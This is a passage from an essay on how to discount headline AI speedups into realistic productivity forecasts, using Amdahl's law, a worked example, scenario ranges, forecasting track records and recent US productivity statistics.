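1. Find out what the figure measures. Write down the unit of time, the baseline and whose time it includes. Depending on those choices, the panel-laying robot LUMI was 0.7 or 3.3 times as fast as people. If the baseline is an older model, as in OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, find out how long a person takes before going further.
2. Replace the best performance with the sustained one. On its fastest house in Florida, Hadrian X laid 58% to 72% as many blocks an hour as in its factory test. For an AI model, use results on ordinary work, where the goal may be vague and some of the information missing.
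3. Add all the human time, including time lost to failures. SAM100 lays bricks about six times as fast as a mason, but with its whole crew counted, output per person rose only 1.3 to 2.0 times.
4. Apply the task share, using Amdahl's law. Measure the share in hours, not in the number of tasks.
5. Convert time into cost. Include rental or computing, setup and any extra coordination. The drilling robot Jaibot cut labour by 76%, and the job still cost 6% more.
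6. Apply adoption. Use the share of the work that people do with the tool, which can be far smaller than the share of people who use it. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of that year.
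7. Add up the savings across the economy and state the elasticity of substitution, σ. Hulten's theorem is enough for small savings. For large ones, calculate the result at more than one value of σ.

A forecaster can skip the earlier steps on the list if the evidence already covers them. METR's trials timed people doing whole tasks with AI, so their results already include checking and failures. The time savings that American workers reported to Bick and colleagues also reflect the task share and adoption. Applying the same discounts again would make the forecast too low.

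### A worked example

In this invented example, an office task takes a person 60 minutes and an AI model 6 minutes, so the headline speedup is tenfold.

The person spends 9 minutes explaining the task and 15 checking the result. One result in five is unusable, and the person then spends 60 minutes doing the task by hand, which adds an average of 12 minutes per task.

6 + 9 + 15 + 12 = 42 minutes

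60 / 42 ≈ 1.4

The task used to take up 40% of the job's time. It now takes 70% as long, so the whole job takes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 of the old time.

1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.14

Suppose workers do half of all such jobs with the tool and half without it.

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88) ≈ 1.06

The tenfold speedup has become a gain of about 6% for the occupation. If "half" means half of the workers, the gain is closer to 7%, because workers with the tool do more than half of the work.

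The money saved depends on the price of computing. If the person's time costs $1 a minute and each attempt costs $3 in computing, a tool that cuts the task from 60 minutes to 42 lowers its cost from $60 to $45. That saves 25% of the money, compared with 30% of the time. At $18 an attempt, the firm would save time but no money, and would have little reason to use the tool.

If the occupation accounts for 10% of the economy's working hours, the task takes 4% of all hours. Workers use the tool for half of that work, and it cuts the time by 30%, so the economy saves 0.6% of its hours. This saving is so small that the result is the same to one decimal place whether σ is 0 or 2. Putting the tenfold speedup straight into the model would have given 3.6% by counting the time saved, or about 9% by using logarithms.

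The example also shows which improvements would help most.

| Change to the example | Expected minutes | Task speedup | Gain on the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 1.4 | 1.14 |
| The model works instantly | 36 | 1.7 | 1.19 |
| One result in 20 fails, instead of one in five | 33 | 1.8 | 1.22 |
| Checking takes 5 minutes | 32 | 1.9 | 1.23 |
| Fewer failures and quicker checking | 23 | 2.6 | 1.33 |

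Making the model instant helps less than making it more reliable. The second row also applies to a worker who does other useful work during the six minutes. Whatever the improvement, the whole job can't get more than 1.67 times faster if the task originally took 40% of the time.

### Why a fixed discount fails

The tenfold speedup in this example is worth about 6%, but that figure would be far too low for a job that AI could do almost entirely. By Amdahl's law, a true tenfold speedup on 40% of a job makes the whole job 1.6 times faster. On 99% of a job, it makes the whole job 9.2 times faster, and most of the discount for task share disappears.

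The discount also shrinks as people learn to use the tool. Suppose that after three years the expected time in the example has fallen to 24 minutes, the tool covers tasks that filled 60% of the job, and workers use it for 70% of that work. The gain for the occupation rises from 1.06 to 1.34. If those figures reach 12 minutes, 80% and 85% after six years, the gain is 2.2. Output per hour would have grown by about 8% a year in the first three years and 18% a year in the next three, even if the headline speedup had been ten throughout. If the tool had never spread beyond the original 40% of the job, the gain after six years would be only 1.4.

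How far a tool spreads usually depends on how firms redesign work around it. The Federal Reserve (2026) argues that using AI effectively will probably require fundamental changes in how businesses work, including retraining and costly experiments, and notes that some firms have abandoned their trials. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), the National Academies likewise expect the full benefits to take time and complementary investment. Electric motors also needed both before they delivered their full benefits.

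Such spending can hide the gains at first. Fortune (2026) describes this pattern as a J-curve, in which firms invest heavily in a new technology before productivity takes off. A discount measured during the investment years would be accurate for that period but much too large afterward.

The discount can grow even as the tool improves. If the model in the example were a hundred times as fast as a person instead of ten, the expected time would fall only to 36.6 minutes and the task speedup would rise from 1.4 to 1.6. The headline speedup would then be 61 times the real one, up from seven times. Someone who watched only that ratio might think AI was becoming less useful. Forecasting the minutes, the task share and the adoption rate separately avoids this mistake.

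### Ranges for a ten-year forecast

Because these inputs are uncertain, a forecast should give a range. The table combines the task share and adoption into one number, the share of all work that people do with AI or hand over to it after ten years. The time saved accounts for all human time, including time spent on failures. The last two columns give the extra annual growth in labour productivity, assuming workers can move freely between tasks.

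| Case | Share of work | Time saved on it | Extra growth, σ = 0 | Extra growth, σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Middle | 25% | 40% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| All computer work | 33% | 80% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Computer work and much physical work | 60% | 80% | 6.8% | 8.7% |

The inputs are judgements, but evidence supports some of them. The cautious case assumes that the share of work done with AI, which Todd reports as 5.7%, will less than double in a decade. Its 20% time saving is close to what workplace trials found with older tools. Anthropic estimates an 80% saving for tasks done with Claude, but that figure doesn't account for failures, so the last two cases require models that rarely fail and rarely need checking.

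The 33% in the third row is Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the share of GDP that comes from cognitive work someone could do from a computer. Software alone therefore can't produce the result in the last row. Robots would also have to do much of the building, cleaning, driving and caring, with few people working alongside them. The last row also assumes that firms can build enough machines and premises for the workers who move.

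Published forecasts cover a similar span. The Forecasting Research Institute cites a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will raise the level of GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in highly exposed countries. In the institute's own survey, economists' median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth around 2050 were 1% and 7%, assuming rapid AI progress. Experts in the survey disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

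Forecasters can easily err by choosing the pessimistic end of the range for every input. If five independent inputs each have a one-in-ten chance of being that bad, the chance that all five are is one in 100,000. In practice the inputs move together, because a better model fails less often, needs less checking and attracts more users, so the range should stay wide at both ends. Forecasters can also err by reporting only the middle case. A 10% chance of the outcome in the last row adds about 0.7 percentage points to the average forecast, more than three times the gain in the cautious case.

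### The record on benchmarks and sales

This procedure would have been too pessimistic about AI itself if it had relied on most people's forecasts. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and the general public missed by the most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

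Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

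Short-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared predictions for the end of 2025 with results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, but the median was 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Most forecasting errors have been underestimates. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament with prize money underestimated benchmark progress, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that forecasters also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

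Revenue also beat most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. However, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year may also be too high.

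Neither benchmark scores nor revenue measures productivity. Benchmark scores are evidence about the failure rate, the checking time and the range of tasks a model can do. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly those improve, so they should expect that part of the discount to shrink faster than they would intuitively expect. Revenue is evidence about adoption and how much buyers expect to gain. A hundred billion dollars of revenue is about 0.3% of America's roughly $30 trillion GDP. If all of it came from Americans and each dollar spent produced three dollars of value, the net gain would be about 0.7% of GDP. Many of the customers are abroad, and some firms are still experimenting, so the American gain could be much smaller.

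Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd agreed with them in 2025, and writes that it has not had such effects. This is only weak support for large discounts, because a forecast of little change is right in most years and would also have been right just before a takeoff.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how quickly forecasts can go out of date. Experts and superforecasters surveyed between 20 April and 11 May expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours 80% of the time. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

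The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If this measure doubled every 131 days, as METR's 50% time horizon has since 2023, it would go from three hours to eight in about six months.

The same panel gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's forecast is therefore close to a forecast of the share of tasks AI can do, so fast progress on software benchmarks doesn't refute it. But if panellists chose 2050 because they expected capabilities to improve slowly, their dates are probably too late. The definition also allows the AI to cost up to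 five times as much as a person, so firms could still find people cheaper for many tasks after AGI arrives.

Extrapolating a trend can also go badly wrong. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams, writing in the 1900s, used the doubling rate of coal output as a guide to progress in general, and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. But coal is an input, and its growth did not carry over to everything people did with it. A forecaster who reads GDP growth directly from a benchmark curve makes a similar mistake.

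### The record on whole jobs

Forecasts that machines would soon take over whole jobs have usually been too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but then had to add cities one at a time.

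Self-driving cars performed impressively in demonstrations years before they had much effect on transport. A car that drives well in one city automates one part of a job that also includes driving in other cities and in bad weather, cleaning and charging the car, and helping passengers. The moderate scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists still listed robotaxis that can drive anywhere a person can as a possible achievement for 2030.

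AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) finds a similar split in office work. Of the five well-known predictions the site had settled by September 2026, the one that came true was about a test, a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses were about jobs: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

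Five predictions are a small sample, and the site picks the most publicized ones, which are likely to be extreme. A forecast can also miss its date and still come true later. Claude now writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's programming tool, so the forecast about code has come true in at least one place, a little late. The radiologist forecast is now five years overdue.

Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate AI on tests and overestimate it on whole jobs. The two errors are consistent if the gap between a task and a job is larger than most people expect. The procedure above would have reduced the second error, but forecasters could not have used it to predict when the gap would close.

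### What the productivity statistics can show

American labour productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth of 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026), then revised it to 2.4% on 8 December (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). It also raised the annualised rate for the third quarter alone from 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. The 0.3-point revision to the yearly figure is larger than the whole annual effect of AI in the cautious case above, so one release isn't enough to tell whether AI is having an effect.

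Productivity growth is steadier when averaged over longer periods. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the average since 1947 is 2.2%, so the recent rate is close to normal, and growth from 2007 to 2019 was unusually slow.

The timing doesn't point clearly to AI either. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts productivity growth since 2022 at 2.4% a year. If the average since the end of 2019 is 2.3%, growth must already have been above 2% a year before generative AI spread, although the pandemic makes those years hard to interpret. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues also conclude that the pickup probably reflects factors that came before generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June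 and found that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They still expect large and lasting effects later.

Changes in who is working can also raise average productivity. The Nightly points out that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, and that temporary employment has fallen sharply. Both changes raise the average without anyone working faster.

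Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes a $400 bet between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects fast productivity growth, and Robert Gordon, who doesn't. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average over the 2020s. It has grown 2.3% a year so far, so Gordon needs growth of less than about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade. Brynjolfsson could win even if AI had contributed very little.

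The best sign of an AI effect comes from the information sector, which includes software. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI appeared, the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual and much faster than the whole economy's. Programmers were early users, so a gain should appear there first.

However, the software sector also includes companies that sell AI. Carollo and colleagues find that model makers now account for a noticeable fraction of its output. A company that earns billions of dollars with a few thousand employees raises the sector's output per hour even if its customers gain nothing. We would need to see the same acceleration in sectors that only buy AI, such as insurance, law or retail, to show that it is making its users more productive.

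Manufacturing productivity shows no sign of accelerating. It fell by 0.1% in the year to the third quarter and has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019, compared with an average of 2.0% since 1987. American factories have bought robots throughout that time, so other factors have offset any gains from them.

A rough calculation suggests why the national effect is hard to see. If AI assisted 5.7% of work at the end of 2025 and saved 30% of the time on it, as in the invented example, it freed about 1.7% of working time. That is a little under 0.6% a year over the three years since ChatGPT's launch, and less if workers didn't use all the saved time to produce more. An effect of that size would matter a great deal over a decade, but immigration, data revisions and the after-effects of the pandemic could easily hide it. The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* (2026) adds that firms may still be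 acquiring and learning new tools instead of rethinking their business.

### What to track

The share of work that people do with AI is the most useful single number, because it combines task share and adoption. Todd expects it to reach 12% by 2027. If it does, the cautious case in the table will be out of date on that input about eight years early. Surveys that measure only whether people use AI at all will soon be uninformative, because most people will say yes.

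Firms could also record how many minutes of human work go into each accepted result, including explaining the task, checking the output and redoing failed attempts. A fall in those minutes would show the discount shrinking before output statistics did. The most important change would be people no longer checking a type of result because it is reliably good, as Epoch has begun to do with its basic charts. People may also stop checking because they are busy or careless, so the record should include errors that customers find later.

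Finished output is a better guide than the volume of work. *The Wire* summarises a study of AI coding agents that found programmers produced more code but did not ship more software, because people could not review it fast enough. In other fields, the equivalent measures are claims settled, patients treated or houses completed per hour worked by everyone involved. For robots, a forecaster should ask for utilisation, the number of people per machine and the number of interventions per hour over a whole project. Falling crew sizes across many ordinary sites would be better evidence than a new record on a test wall.

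In national data, the comparison to watch is between industries that use AI heavily and those that don't, leaving out the companies that sell it. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that the workers most exposed to replacement are not the ones who gain most from AI's help, so industry averages may hide both effects. Total factor productivity matters as well as output per hour, because data centres and robots are expensive and output per hour leaves out their cost. Workers' share of income is also worth following, though many things besides AI affect it. It fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

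For AI research itself, forecasters have started to look beyond benchmarks. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Its forecasters first based that date on METR's time horizon, and now also consider revenue and uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the company's own work. Which of the two a company would give up is hard to observe, but the choice would reflect reviewing, failures and all the other drawbacks that a benchmark leaves out.
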